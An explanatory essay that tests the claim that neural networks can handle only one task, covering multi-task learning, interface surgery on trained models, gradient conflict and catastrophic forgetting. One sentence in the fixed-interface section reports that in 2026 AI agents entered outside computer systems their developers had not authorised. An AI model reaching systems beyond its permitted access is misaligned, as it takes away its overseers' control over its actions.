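# Can neural networks reason over more than one task? The argument that they cannot, and the evidence from multi-task and tool-using systems

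## What does it mean to say that a neural network can handle only one task?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, puts them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs another list of numbers, such as a probability for each of a thousand labels. To train a network, engineers start with random weights, then repeatedly run the network on examples, score the results, and shift every weight slightly in whichever direction improves the score. Almost every prominent AI system of the past decade was trained this way.

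Critics have often said that each neural network can do only one task, meaning a kind of problem with its own inputs, outputs and standard of success. Captioning an image is one task and playing chess is another. On this view, no amount of progress at playing Go or labelling photographs brings anyone closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

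### Training objectives and tokens

The score that training improves is the training objective. When lower is better, engineers call it the loss. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, makes a good concrete case, because Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give its loss in one line. The network takes a board position and puts out a set of move probabilities **p** and a forecast v of the result. The program plays against itself, searching ahead from each position, and then adjusts its weights θ to reduce

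l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), so the first term grows with the error in the forecast. **π** is the set of move probabilities from the search, and the second term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach **π**. The last term penalizes large weights.

That loss belongs to board games, but the general recipe does not. In supervised learning, where every example comes with a right answer, training minimises the average error over n examples:

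(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the right answer and ℓ a measure of how far off the network was. Nothing in this expression requires all n examples to come from one task. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a policy essay with a plain account of the technology, accordingly defines the loss by performance at "one or more tasks". The examples do need a common format, since the same function has to accept every x and produce every y.

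Large language models (LLMs) use tokens as their common format. A token is a piece of a word, or an encoded patch of an image. An LLM takes a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To answer a request, the software running the model turns the request into tokens, picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. The first and longest stage of training therefore has a single objective, which is easy to confuse with a single task, but that objective covers tasks as different as translation, arithmetic and legal summary.

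### The piano request

Suppose someone gives an AI system a photo of a room and asks it to draw the room with the furniture rearranged to fit a piano. The system needs image understanding, which means taking an image as input and answering questions or reasoning about it, such as where the door is, how much wall is free, and whether the sofa could go under the window. It also needs image generation, which means producing or editing an image. These skills have different standards of success. A system could describe the room perfectly but draw it badly, or draw an attractive room in which the piano blocks the doorway. Doing the task properly takes composition, the use of two or more skills together on a problem that none of them solves alone.

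The simplest system for this request is a pipeline, in which the output of one separately trained model is the input of the next. A captioning network turns the photograph into a paragraph, and a drawing network turns the paragraph into a picture. The drawing network has to fill in whatever the caption leaves out, such as the pattern of the rug. A more flexible design relies on tool use, in which a model calls an outside program or another model and receives the result as input. The model that chooses which tool to call, when to call it and what input to give it is called the controller. It can evaluate the first drawing and call the tool again for another. A third option is a unified multimodal model, a single network trained both to interpret the photograph and to generate the picture, so that the photograph can shape the new picture without passing through a caption.

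These designs also learn differently. End-to-end training uses errors in the final picture to adjust every stage, including the one that processes the photograph. The captioning network in a pipeline gets no such correction. Training one set of weights on several tasks is called multi-task learning, and it carries a risk of interference. For example, a model might become worse at describing rooms because its developers also trained it to draw them.

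The harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. A module is any part of a system that does a specialised job and exchanges limited information with the rest. General capability means competence over a wide range of tasks, including ones the builders did not prepare for, so a system built to redraw rooms for furniture shops shows little of it by doing that task.

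### Where the description came from

The phrase "narrow AI" is older than the networks that people now apply it to. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, said in a talk that he believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from the inventor Ray Kurzweil (Goertzel, 2007). In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that Kurzweil contrasted it with "strong AI", a usage Goertzel disliked, partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning. The phrase did not refer to neural networks in particular. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a narrow system that worked by search and hand-made rules.

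In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. That same week, Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the win a relatively narrow achievement. The article argued that a device with no irrelevant abilities will beat a more general one at any well-defined job, as a hoe beats a hand axe at digging. This efficiency argument explains why engineers build specialized systems, but it gives no reason to think they can't build general ones.

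In May 2018 The Next Web's *Why the leap to general AI still can’t happen yet* said that AlphaGo could not play chess, sort images or drive a car, and extended the point to most of the AI in daily use. But it also said that the deep-learning framework under AlphaGo could be used for many tasks, and it defined narrow AI as covering a task "or group of tasks". TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* (2021), which VentureBeat also carried, gave as examples StarCraft programs that could not play a slightly different game at amateur level and networks that could find signs of breast cancer in a mammogram but could not tell a cat from a dog.

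The statements described those systems fairly, but what one set of weights did does not establish what neural networks can do. AlphaZero is a good example. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except that they rescaled the random noise that makes the program explore. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training and the leading shogi program in under two. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. But the researchers trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so each network specialized in one game even though the method worked for all three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, observes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, but such a network has had no training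 on Go. Testing whether one network could learn both games would require training it on both, which this experiment did not do.

Academic versions of the complaint were more careful. In *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, Świechowski (2022) called the deep networks of the day "narrow AI" and gave the example of a chess program that cannot form a sentence. He wrote in March 2022, when GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) was among the largest networks in existence, that transfer between really diverse tasks had not succeeded on a large scale. He explicitly declined to call full multi-task learning impossible, and described it as early research with very limited applications.

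The best-known phrase for this idea comes from *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022), published that spring, in which the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt called current AI systems "singular task-achieving architectures". He was referring to Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, AlphaGo, the StarCraft program AlphaStar and the protein-folding program AlphaFold. His evidence was that success in one field is hard to transfer to another. IBM, for example, tried to turn Watson into a physician and got assistants for routine tasks. But he also wrote that GPT-3 "can be adapted to work on a wide range of tasks", which is hard to reconcile with his description. Shadbolt did not expect artificial general intelligence soon, but he made clear that he did not consider it impossible in principle.

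Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible in principle. The University at Buffalo announced the book in August 2022, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*, though its copyright page is dated 2023. Their argument is different from the one-task claim, though readers could easily take it for the strongest form of that claim. If it is sound, it applies to a network that handles a thousand tasks as well as to one that handles a single task. Landgrebe and Smith do say that AlphaGo's method suits only a narrow set of problems, but their case against AGI rests on the complexity of the brain. They argue that an AGI would have to be a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the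 system's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that such models of complex systems are impossible.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, who reviewed that book, stated the one-task description most plainly. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) says that a narrow system typically does "only the one task it was designed for", so chess programs cannot see or solve algebra problems. He wrote this in July 2023 with the systems of AI textbooks in mind, and in that passage he mentioned ChatGPT only in a footnote on language processing. He offered the description as a definition, not as a limit on what anyone could build. He thought Landgrebe and Smith had shown that AGI is difficult with present mathematics, but not that it is logically impossible. He also thought an AGI need only perform within the human range, without copying a brain. In January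 2024, *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) used slightly looser wording, describing most AI as limited to one task or a handful, as part of an argument from network architecture.

Landgrebe and Smith maintained their position in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They answered the evidence from LLM benchmarks by pointing out that a low average error on training and test data guarantees nothing once the world starts to produce data of another kind. This objection concerns novelty and bears on general capability, but it has very little to do with the number of tasks a network can handle.

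### Four claims in one sentence

"A neural network can handle only one task" can mean any of these:

1. The learning claim: one network cannot learn many tasks.
2. The single-request claim: a network cannot deal with several tasks in one request.
3. The combination claim: a network cannot combine skills that it learned separately.
4. The assembly claim: where a system does combine tasks, an assembly of programs does it and not the network.

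The cat-and-dog examples from the press suggest the learning claim. One set of weights that does well on several tasks, each by its own standard, would refute it. A stricter version is that a network cannot learn many tasks without getting worse at some. Refuting that requires comparing the network with specialist networks of similar size and training. Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorems, under which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed range of inputs. They conclude that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, which removes one possible ground for the learning claim. A function that handles chess positions in one way and Go positions in another is still a single function. The theorems do not establish whether training on finite data will find it.

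To refute the single-request claim, a tester would put several unrelated problems into one prompt and get right answers to all of them. But a model that is right 90% of the time on single questions would get ten out of ten only about 35% of the time even if the questions did not interfere with each other, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The tester would therefore need to compare the model's accuracy per question when the questions share a prompt with its accuracy when each is asked alone.

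Świechowski supplied a test of the combination claim. A photograph of a lunar crater is ambiguous, because a hollow lit from one side looks like a bump lit from the other. If the photograph has the time of day printed on it, a person can work out where the sun was and tell which it is. He thought it unlikely that one model would learn both to classify the image and to interpret the text on it. A model that did so without having trained on that combination would be evidence against the claim. That condition is hard to check because training data now include much of the web; Landgrebe and Smith cite an OpenAI audit of February 2026 in which leading models could reproduce some reference answers to a public programming benchmark.

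*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a subtler form of the combination claim. It holds that networks reason systematically only with the help of added techniques, and that nothing in their architecture ensures it. As evidence, it cites their persistent difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. That evidence no longer holds, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles. The point about architecture could still be right, since a network can reason systematically without its design guaranteeing that it will.

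Part of the assembly claim can be tested by taking away the other programs and seeing whether one network can still turn the photograph into the rearranged room. Whether an assembly's success should count depends on what "general" means, which no experiment will settle. Świechowski wrote that human intelligence is not a portfolio of specialised algorithms, and that people use one brain for everything. Rapaport's definition of AGI requires a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated fashion, and a well-coordinated assembly might meet it.

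Evidence against one of these claims often does not count against the others. A network trained on both chess and Go would refute the learning claim, but it would still receive one position at a time and would never need to combine the two games. A chatbot that answers ten unrelated questions in one reply has not combined those tasks either. A controller that meets the piano request by calling a drawing program does not refute even the learning claim with respect to drawing, because the network that draws may do nothing else. The claims are not fully independent, since a network that combines two skills within its own weights must have learned both. But showing that a network has many separate skills does not show that it can combine them.

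## How does the argument from fixed architecture run, and which of its premises hold?

Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, tried to show that the limits of AI systems follow from the way engineers build neural networks. His paper *The AI Race* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, January 2024) covers game-playing programs, image generators, and assistants such as ChatGPT that run on LLMs. All three rely on deep networks, which have many layers of arithmetic between input and output. Sublime reasoned that they must therefore share the same limits, and that most future systems would too. He concluded that such networks are a poor basis for AGI.

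Sublime defines AGI as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can do, only faster and better, and that would also be adaptable, creative and able to remember problems it had encountered before. A system could fall well short of that standard and still handle hundreds of tasks. So some of his premises could be true, and could even count against AGI as he defines it, without supporting the claim that a network can do only one task.

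### Fixed inputs and outputs

Sublime starts by arguing that a network's input and output layers have a fixed structure, so the network can't accept or produce anything its engineers didn't design them for.

This description fits game-playing systems such as OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an input of about 16,000 values per step, such as the health and position of each unit, and an output chosen from a list of game actions. Neither the input nor the output has a place for a sentence or a photograph.

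The interface of a language model is just as fixed, but it restricts the content much less. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Qwen3.8-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, works. The model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a table with a row of 5,120 numbers for each token. The software looks up the rows for a piece of text and feeds them in. The vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, the small units in which computers store text, so the model can take in any text, including newly invented words. Sublime worried that a system would struggle to understand words missing from its original vocabulary. A model will still do badly in a language that it never trained on, but the cause is the training data, not the input layer.

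Computer code is text too, and so is a request to a calculator or a search engine. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Bolmo* that researchers can also turn audio and images into tokens. A fixed set of tokens doesn't imply that a network can do only one kind of task, just as a typewriter's fixed set of keys doesn't limit it to one kind of letter.

Herbert Roitblat, another sceptic about AGI, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). He objects that current models treat every problem as one of learning patterns in language. That may be a bad way to handle some problems, but in objecting to it he takes for granted that one interface can accept them all.

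Sublime's boldest conclusion also rests on the fixed interface. He says it is "absolutely impossible" for a neural network to start connecting to systems it was never supposed to reach, as escaped AIs do in fiction. In 2026, AI agents (models that act through software) got into outside computer systems that their developers had not authorised them to use. Sublime mistakes the format of an output for a limit on its effects. If the software around a model runs the commands the model writes, the model can affect whatever those commands can reach, without any change to its layers.

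### Retraining from scratch

Sublime extends his point to the layers just behind the input, which extract features (patterns that later layers can use, such as the edges in a photograph). He argues that telling cats from dogs takes a different design of early layers than analysing medical images does, and that training narrows the possibilities further. He offers no experiment to support this. He adds that engineers cannot fix the problem by altering the network, because any change of architecture produces a new network that needs training from scratch.

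The argument depends heavily on the claim that a network must be retrained from scratch to take new inputs. If engineers can add inputs to a trained network, its original inputs matter much less. Sublime also weakens the claim by granting that the new network could reuse knowledge from the old one, which means it would not really start from scratch.

OpenAI Five was already a counterexample in 2019. Over ten months its engineers altered it more than twenty times. They added observations and enlarged layers, and they kept up with new versions of the game, in one case only eight days before the match against the champions. Each time they carried on training from the old weights. Berner and colleagues call the method surgery, and its aim in the simplest case is

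π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

where π is the old network and π̂ the altered one. In words, the altered network should start out by behaving exactly as the old one did. It is easy to see how this can work for a new input. If the weights on that input start at zero, it has no effect on the result, and further training can then adjust those weights until the input becomes useful.

The same project gives Sublime some support. Berner and colleagues describe training from scratch as the safe and common response to such changes. When they trained a fresh network on the final design, it became stronger than the much-altered one, whose performance had levelled off. Surgery probably lowered OpenAI Five's peak skill, but the network did not have to start learning from scratch again.

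More recently, Minixhofer and colleagues replaced the whole text interface of a language model. They turned Olmo 3, a model with seven billion weights that reads pieces of words, into Bolmo, which reads and writes bytes. They first froze the old network and trained new input and output layers around it until the combination imitated the original. Then they trained everything together on 39.3 billion tokens, by their estimate less than 1% of a typical budget for initial training. Bolmo scored 75.1 on tests of spelling and characters, compared with 56.0 for Olmo 3, though its training data included exercises for this skill. Its average in mathematics was lower, at 48.9 compared with 55.3. On most other groups of tests, the two models were within two points of each other. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to continued training itself rather than to the switch to bytes.

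Zhang and colleagues made a more drastic change to Qwen3.8-27B. They cut its vocabulary to 384 entries, made up of the 256 bytes and some special symbols, and then trained it further. This is a useful test of Sublime's point about early layers because the original model had almost never met Chinese characters as separate bytes. At first the altered model predicted Chinese text poorly, with an error of 3.02 bits per byte. The first stage of training reduced the error to 0.90, but the model still could not connect the bytes with what it had learned earlier. It translated none of twelve technical terms correctly from English to Chinese after that stage, and all twelve after the second.

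The training took 178.6 hours on eight graphics processors and covered about 7 gigabytes of text, or roughly two billion of the old tokens. The original model had trained on tens of trillions. The altered model did about as well as the original on four comparisons in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and lost four to six points on three others. It also produced about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second. Zhang and colleagues have not released the weights, so outsiders can't yet test the model.

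Both projects changed the format of text, which is a smaller step than adding a new kind of data. For images, engineers usually start with an existing image network and language model. The image network, or vision encoder, turns a picture into rows of numbers. A small set of new weights, often called an adapter, converts these into rows of the length the language model uses, and the software places them in the sequence next to the rows for words. The adapter needs training, but the two large networks can start from their existing weights.

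Qwen3.8-27B has a vision encoder of this kind, with 0.46 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues left it frozen while they retrained the language part on text alone. During the second stage, the model's score on a Chinese-language test of questions about images rose from 65.2% to 72.2%. The connection between the encoder and the language model therefore still worked after a complete change of text interface, although this does not show how well an encoder works with a model that never had one. To recover some of the lost speed, the team also trained a new output part that predicts up to 15 bytes ahead, keeping the rest of the network frozen.

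Even if Sublime were right that every new input requires retraining from scratch, the retrained network would still be a neural network, and it would have the new input. Retraining would be a large expense for developers and a good reason to call any one trained network inflexible, but it would not limit what neural networks in general can learn to do.

### Objectives and gradients

Sublime argues that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights during training, restricts the tasks the network can learn. For many tasks, he says, nobody knows the best answer, which makes an objective hard to write down. The objective must also be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the weights must produce smooth changes in the score.

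Winning a video game looks like a clear case of what he has in mind. The game engine is hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody can differentiate a victory. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, gets round this. Suppose that a network chooses action a with probability π(a), and that the reward for that action is R(a). The average reward is

J = Σ π(a) R(a)

If ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the weights, then

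∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

The reward only multiplies another term, so it doesn't have to be differentiable, though the network's probabilities do. The last expression is an average over the network's actions, so a program can estimate it by playing many games and making the choices that led to high rewards more likely. OpenAI Five learned by a refined version of this method. The reward can also be a person's rating of an answer, or a 1 if code passes its tests and a 0 if it fails. Nobody needs to know the best move or answer in advance. Sublime's own account includes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without that knowledge, purely by playing against itself.

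Sublime is right that a good objective can be hard to find. The designers of OpenAI Five rewarded it for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and found these extra signals important. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their model from repeating itself by training it to prefer good samples to repetitive ones, and the share of bad samples fell to 0.2%. But of the 252 answers that included some reasoning, 211 now had fewer than 60 characters of it, because the selection rule had favoured the shortest good samples, which tended to skip the reasoning. Problems like this are common and can be serious, but they make it hard to get the behaviour developers want on one task as well as on many, so they don't show that an objective can cover only one. Next-token prediction is differentiable, and Sublime himself lists both translation and programming among the abilities of LLMs.

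Sublime also makes two smaller complaints about gradient descent. He points out that it can settle on a solution that is not the best one available. That is true, but a network can be good at many tasks without being the best possible network. He also says that gradient-based learning has no place for hard rules. Training cannot guarantee that a network will always obey a rule, but engineers can put rules next to the network. AlphaGo searched through legal moves, and OpenAI Five bought its items using a human-written script. Whether the network deserves credit for what the combined system does is a question for the assembly claim.

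### Three families of AI

Sublime writes in his conclusion that the existence of his three categories is "proof enough of the lack of general purpose". This is the weakest step in the paper, because he said when he introduced the categories that they were arbitrary and that he chose them for readability. Categories chosen for that reason cannot prove anything about the systems he sorts into them.

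Even if the division were a natural one, it would only describe what developers had built by 2023. They would have built separate products for drawing and conversation if a single network could not do both, but also if nobody had yet found such a network worth the money to build. Developers have since trained single networks for both. By Sublime's own description, the assistants could already converse, translate between many languages, write programs and solve some logic problems.

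His discussion of the StarCraft program AlphaStar contains better evidence than a count of product categories. The early version of AlphaStar failed to adapt. It could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, while a human beginner has no trouble with a new map.

### The learning function L

Sublime's most technical argument is about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves until they could answer everything. He defines a function L that measures how far a trained network's ability extends beyond its training examples. L is negative if the network does badly even on the examples (underfitting), zero if it handles the examples and nothing else (overfitting), and positive if it generalises to new problems. It depends on S_X, the size and quality of the set of examples relative to the difficulty of the problem, and on S_A, the size of that set relative to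 the complexity of the network. It also depends on the two complexities themselves. The journal prints these properties, among others:

∂L/∂S_X ≥ 0 and ∂L/∂S_A ≥ 0

L → 0 as S_X → ∞, and L → 0 as S_A → ∞

The first line means that L never decreases as the number of examples grows. The second means that L approaches zero as that number grows without limit. Together, they rule out every positive value of L. If L were 0.2 for some number of examples, it would be at least 0.2 for every larger number, so it could not approach zero. As printed, the equation therefore implies that no network ever generalises. But Sublime describes successful generalisation as one of the three possible outcomes of training, and says that L must be positive if an AI is to match people after learning from a narrow set of examples.

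The obvious repair is to let L rise at first and fall later. This fits Sublime's argument that, for a fixed network and a fixed problem, each round of training brings less improvement than the last, until improvement stops. The repaired version still doesn't establish a limit on ability. Suppose L is the share of a finite set of problems the network can solve, minus the share its training examples cover. This gives L the sign Sublime wants in all three cases. If the examples cover 10% of the problems and the network solves 50%, L is 0.4. If they cover 90% and it solves 99%, L is 0.09. L has dropped by more than three-quarters while the network's ability has almost doubled. When the examples cover all the problems and the network solves them all, L is zero because there is nothing left to generalise to.

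Sublime thinks the space of problems for a general AI is probably infinite, in which case the examples could never cover it. It would then be more worrying if L tended to zero. But he lists L's tending to zero as a known property, without a derivation or data. Shrinking gains also don't have to add up to a limited total. If the nth round of training adds 1/n to a system's ability, the gains tend to zero, yet the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any number. Some processes of this kind do level off, and self-training may well be one of them. The properties of L don't determine whether it is, though measurements could.

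### Frozen weights and the need for data

Sublime's paper does not seem to have drawn a published reply. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, reprinted its abstract in 2025. By then, Sublime and Renna (2024) had written in *Is ChatGPT Massively Used by Students Nowadays?* that LLMs "can be seen as foundational components" in the development of AGI, because they can take on new tasks without any change to their weights and because developers can extend them with outside tools and continual learning. The remark comes from the background section of a survey of students, so "retraction" would be too strong a word for it, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI.

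The original argument is right that a network's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. An LLM can use instructions and examples in its prompt, but doing so does not change its weights. One of Sublime's conditions for AGI was remembering past problems, which a network with frozen weights can do only if something outside the weights keeps the record. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, bases a similar argument on the fact that such networks are static and cannot restructure themselves. People also planned and carried out every alteration to OpenAI Five, Bolmo and the Qwen model. Roitblat's argument rests mainly on this dependence on people, who supply the problems, the architecture and the data. These facts mean that a trained network has limited means of taking on a task that is new both to it and to its builders, but they do not imply that it is restricted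 to one task.

Sublime is also right that neural networks need far more data than people do. He calculates that AlphaGo Zero played 196 million games against itself, which would take a person 44,750 years at two hours a game. Someone who played five such games every day for thirty years would get through about 55,000, so the program needed over 3,500 times as many. It did become stronger than any human player, and it started with only the rules, whereas a person learning Go already knows a good deal about planning and opponents. Language models need even more data. Sublime says LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, was trained on 1.4 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need well over 20,000 years to read that much.

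A network can need a lot of data and still handle many tasks, because much of what it learns in its first training carries over. The conversions to bytes show this, since they needed little extra training. The need for data matters most for tasks that are unlike anything in the training data and have few examples of their own. A person can often learn such a task in an afternoon, but AlphaStar's trouble with unfamiliar maps suggests how badly a network can do on one.

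## Can one network learn many tasks without losing some of them?

Researchers had single networks doing several tasks at once by the 1990s, so the claim that a network can learn only one task was already false when people applied it to AlphaGo. The stricter claim, that a network can learn more tasks only by getting worse at some of them, is harder to dismiss because this does sometimes happen.

### Shared weights and shared features

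Engineers usually train one network on several tasks by adding up the losses:

L(θ) = a₁L₁(θ) + a₂L₂(θ) + … + aₖLₖ(θ)

All the tasks share the weights θ. Lᵢ is the average error on task i, and the multiplier aᵢ sets how much that task counts. Showing the network more examples of a task has much the same effect as raising its multiplier.

Training one network on several tasks can make it better at them. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to choose a steering direction from a simulated strip of road 32 pixels wide. Some networks learned only to steer, while another also learned eight more tasks, such as finding the edges of the road and telling whether it had one lane or two. All nine of its outputs used the same middle layer of 16 units. Both kinds of network trained on the same images. The nine-task network's steering error was about 16% lower than the best single-task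 result and 28% lower than the average one. It was clearly better at five of the other tasks and about equal at the remaining three.

The likely reason is that a unit that detects the edge of the road is useful for steering, but steering examples alone give a weak signal for building one. The edge-finding task trains that unit directly, and the steering output can then use it. To check that the benefit came from this extra information, Caruana randomly shuffled the answers for the extra tasks among the images. The network still had as many outputs to train, but the extra answers were now useless, and the advantage disappeared.

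He also trained one network on 120 artificial functions and looked at which middle units each function relied on. Functions with more in common shared more units, while unrelated functions tended to use different ones, although the training data didn't label any of them as related. One set of weights can therefore keep unrelated tasks partly separate, and later mixture-of-experts designs build in this kind of separation.

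But Caruana also found weak evidence that joint training can make a network worse at some tasks. When a network learned to predict what a robot would sense one, two, four and eight metres ahead, joint training reduced the error at eight metres by 10.9% and raised it at one metre by 2.7%. The increase was not statistically significant, but he suspected that joint training may often improve performance on hard tasks while worsening it on easy ones.

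### Conflicting gradients

A gradient lists how fast a loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a network has only two weights, and that at some point in training the gradients for tasks A and B are

g_A = (4, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1)

Lowering the first weight helps A and harms B, while lowering the second helps both. If the tasks count equally, the combined gradient is (3, 2), and with a step size of 0.01 the weights change by (−0.03, −0.02). Multiplying each gradient by this change gives the approximate effect on each loss:

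A: 4 × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.02) = −0.14

B: (−1) × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.02) = +0.01

The step lowers the total loss by 0.13, but the network gets slightly worse at B.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, as it is here. Its method removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the example, g_A becomes (2.5, 2.5) and g_B becomes roughly (−0.29, 1.18). A step along their sum lowers A's loss by about 0.125 and B's by about 0.015. Doubling B's multiplier would also have lowered both losses, A's by 0.11 and B's by 0.01. Neither fix is reliable in general. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that gradient surgery works well only if the program handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always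 be right.

A conflict between tasks at one training step need not make the network permanently worse at either, since later steps can recover what was lost. When joint training settles, the combined gradient is zero. Either both tasks' gradients have vanished and the tasks no longer conflict, or the gradients cancel exactly and any small improvement in one task harms the other. Cancellation is more likely when the network is small and its tasks have little in common.

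### Learning one task after another

Much of the evidence that networks lose old skills comes from training them on one task after another. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the classic experiment, in which McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a network 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then taught it 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had fallen to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of them. This loss is now called catastrophic forgetting.

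In the two-weight example, training on B alone changes the weights by (0.01, −0.01), which lowers B's loss by 0.02 and raises A's by 0.03. If the network were trained on both tasks together, A's growing error would soon affect the combined gradient and push the weights back. Nothing corrects the increase in sequential training because the loss doesn't include A.

Catastrophic forgetting doesn't prove that one network can't learn many tasks. McCloskey and Cohen showed that a network can lose a task it no longer practises, but their result leaves open whether the same weights could handle both the old task and the new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing together, and then on digits alone. The network learned both tasks in the first stage, so it evidently had room for both. Its skill with clothing declined only in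 the second stage.

French describes a parallel in rats. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 seconds again, and they relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. French thinks a standard network would behave almost the same way. He also reports that networks that seem to have forgotten everything can often relearn it much faster than they first learned it, so testing only whether a network still gives the old answers can exaggerate the loss.

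Even so, this is a serious limitation for any system meant to keep learning after its release. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) says deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to learn continually. Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones, but they must then keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how developers train it. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers that the model produces itself. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to teach a language model with three billion weights mathematics, chemistry and tool use, one at a time, and retested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Its benchmark scores hardly changed after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning led to similar scores on the new tasks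 but caused substantial forgetting, which was worst when the new task was mathematics.

They found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured the distance by the average, over inputs x from the new task, of

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to output y, π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability, and the sum runs over all outputs. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language model.

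The digit task helps explain why. The network only had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever even label it already favoured. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice of even labels forced it to change its outputs much more, with no gain in accuracy. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead picked the correct labels that required the least change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of labels mattered more than the algorithm.

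### GPT-2 and T5

Caruana's networks had a separate output for each task. Language models don't need separate outputs, because text can describe the task as well as the input and the answer. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes this as modelling p(output | input, task) instead of p(output | input). The paper's model, OpenAI's GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next token in about eight million web documents.

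Without further training, GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight collections of text. These tests all measured text prediction, so they show a range of subjects more than a range of tasks. Reading comprehension is better evidence that GPT-2 can do different tasks. On a test of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of that test.

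Google's T5 model provided a direct comparison between joint and separate training. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how its developers wrote every task as text in and text out, which reduced multi-task learning to mixing data sets. They drew examples from task m with probability

r_m = min(e_m, K) / Σ min(e_n, K)

where e_m is the number of examples for that task and K is a cap. Without a cap, a task with a million examples would get 99% of the training and a task with ten thousand would get 1%. A cap of 50,000 changes the shares to 83% and 17%.

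Networks trained on many tasks jointly did worse on most of them than networks that learned from unlabelled text first and then trained on each task separately. On GLUE, a group of tests of language understanding, joint training averaged 81.42, compared with 83.28 for separate training. On SuperGLUE, a harder group, joint training scored 67.30 and separate training 71.36, and on English-to-French translation the scores were 36.30 and 39.82. News summarisation was unaffected. When the developers gave every task an equal share of the joint training, regardless of how much data it had, the GLUE score dropped to 76.13.

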